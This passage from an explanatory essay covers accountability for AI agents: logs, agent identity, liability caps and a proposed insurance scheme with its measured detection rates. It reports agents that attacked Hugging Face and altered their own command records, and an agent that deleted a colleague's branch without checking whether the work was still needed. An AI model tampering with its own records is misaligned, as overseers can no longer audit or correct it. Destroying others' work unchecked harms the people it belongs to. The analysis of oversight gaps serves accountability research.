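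Logs can make it possible to trace an action later, and OpenAI wouldn't have found the Medicare breach without them. But the logs existed for weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed what they contained, and someone has to read them in time for the victim to benefit. By October, the company's review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough in this case.

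The party with the best logs is often the one a claim would target. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a serious weakness, especially since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered their own command records. Keeping logs out of the agent's reach, as AWS advises, deals with tampering by the agent, but a victim is better protected if someone outside the company also holds a copy.

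Logs are more useful when each agent has its own identity, as Amazon's agents do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among the ten principles of the Singapore Consensus. They also observe that responsibility for managing agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, so it is more important that their records can be matched.

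Services Australia needed to know from its own logs that a visitor was an OpenAI agent and how to reach the people running it, so an identity that only the deployer can see wouldn't have helped. An intermediary might still hide an identity that websites can see. OpenAI's agents retrieved data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through third-party browsing and download services, so the site's logs may have shown the service's name instead of OpenAI's. A public identity system would work best if websites refused unidentified agents, but that could also shut out people who have good reasons to browse anonymously.

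The TechRadar article points out that a record of an agent's actions reveals almost nothing about why it took them, and recommends logging its reasoning as well. An agent's stated reasons can be unreliable, though. Some explanations are easier to recover. If the agent deleted "billing-fix" with a script that selected every branch unchanged for ninety days, the colleague can see from the script why her branch was deleted. But perhaps nobody can tell her why the agent chose ninety days, or why it didn't check whether anyone still needed the work.

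### Insurance and guaranteed payments

Even when everyone agrees who was responsible, the contract may limit what the victim can recover. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A company paying $200 a month could usually recover no more than $2,400, even if the database it lost was worth far more. Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund as a gesture of goodwill.

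Hua and colleagues propose a form of insurance in which an agent's provider sets money aside to back specific promises. For example, it might promise that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. Software records the agent's tool calls and sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record, so that any later change to the record can be detected. A user who suspects a broken promise pays a deposit and files a claim. The provider then has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. If the record shows a violation, or if the provider can't produce a matching record, the user gets a fixed payment and the deposit back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the deposit.

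In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained violations. This rose to 79.8% when Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record permissions and other security details in a structured form. Many of the missed violations depended on information that appeared only in conversation. Claude Code's automated reviewer also has trouble establishing consent there.

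The system also wrongly found violations in 6.7% of clean runs, or 7.4% with the improved records. A dishonest user who filed a claim after every clean session would therefore win about one time in 15. A deposit of around 8% of the payment would make this unprofitable on average, so false claims look manageable if the rates hold outside the tests.

The larger limits are in what the insurance covers. It can enforce only promises that a program can check, and it assumes the provider has installed the recording software honestly. The payment is fixed in advance, so it may be no closer to the real loss than a cap on liability. Only someone registered as a claimant for the session can file, so an outsider such as Services Australia could not.

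The scheme could also bring back the problem with approval clicks. Hua and colleagues tested, among other promises, that an agent will take no destructive action without permission. The provider pays if the agent deletes "billing-fix" without asking, but if an exhausted developer clicks "allow" first, the agent has kept its promise and this policy pays nothing for the same lost work. A provider backing such a promise would have a financial reason to make its agent ask for permission often, even if nobody read the requests.
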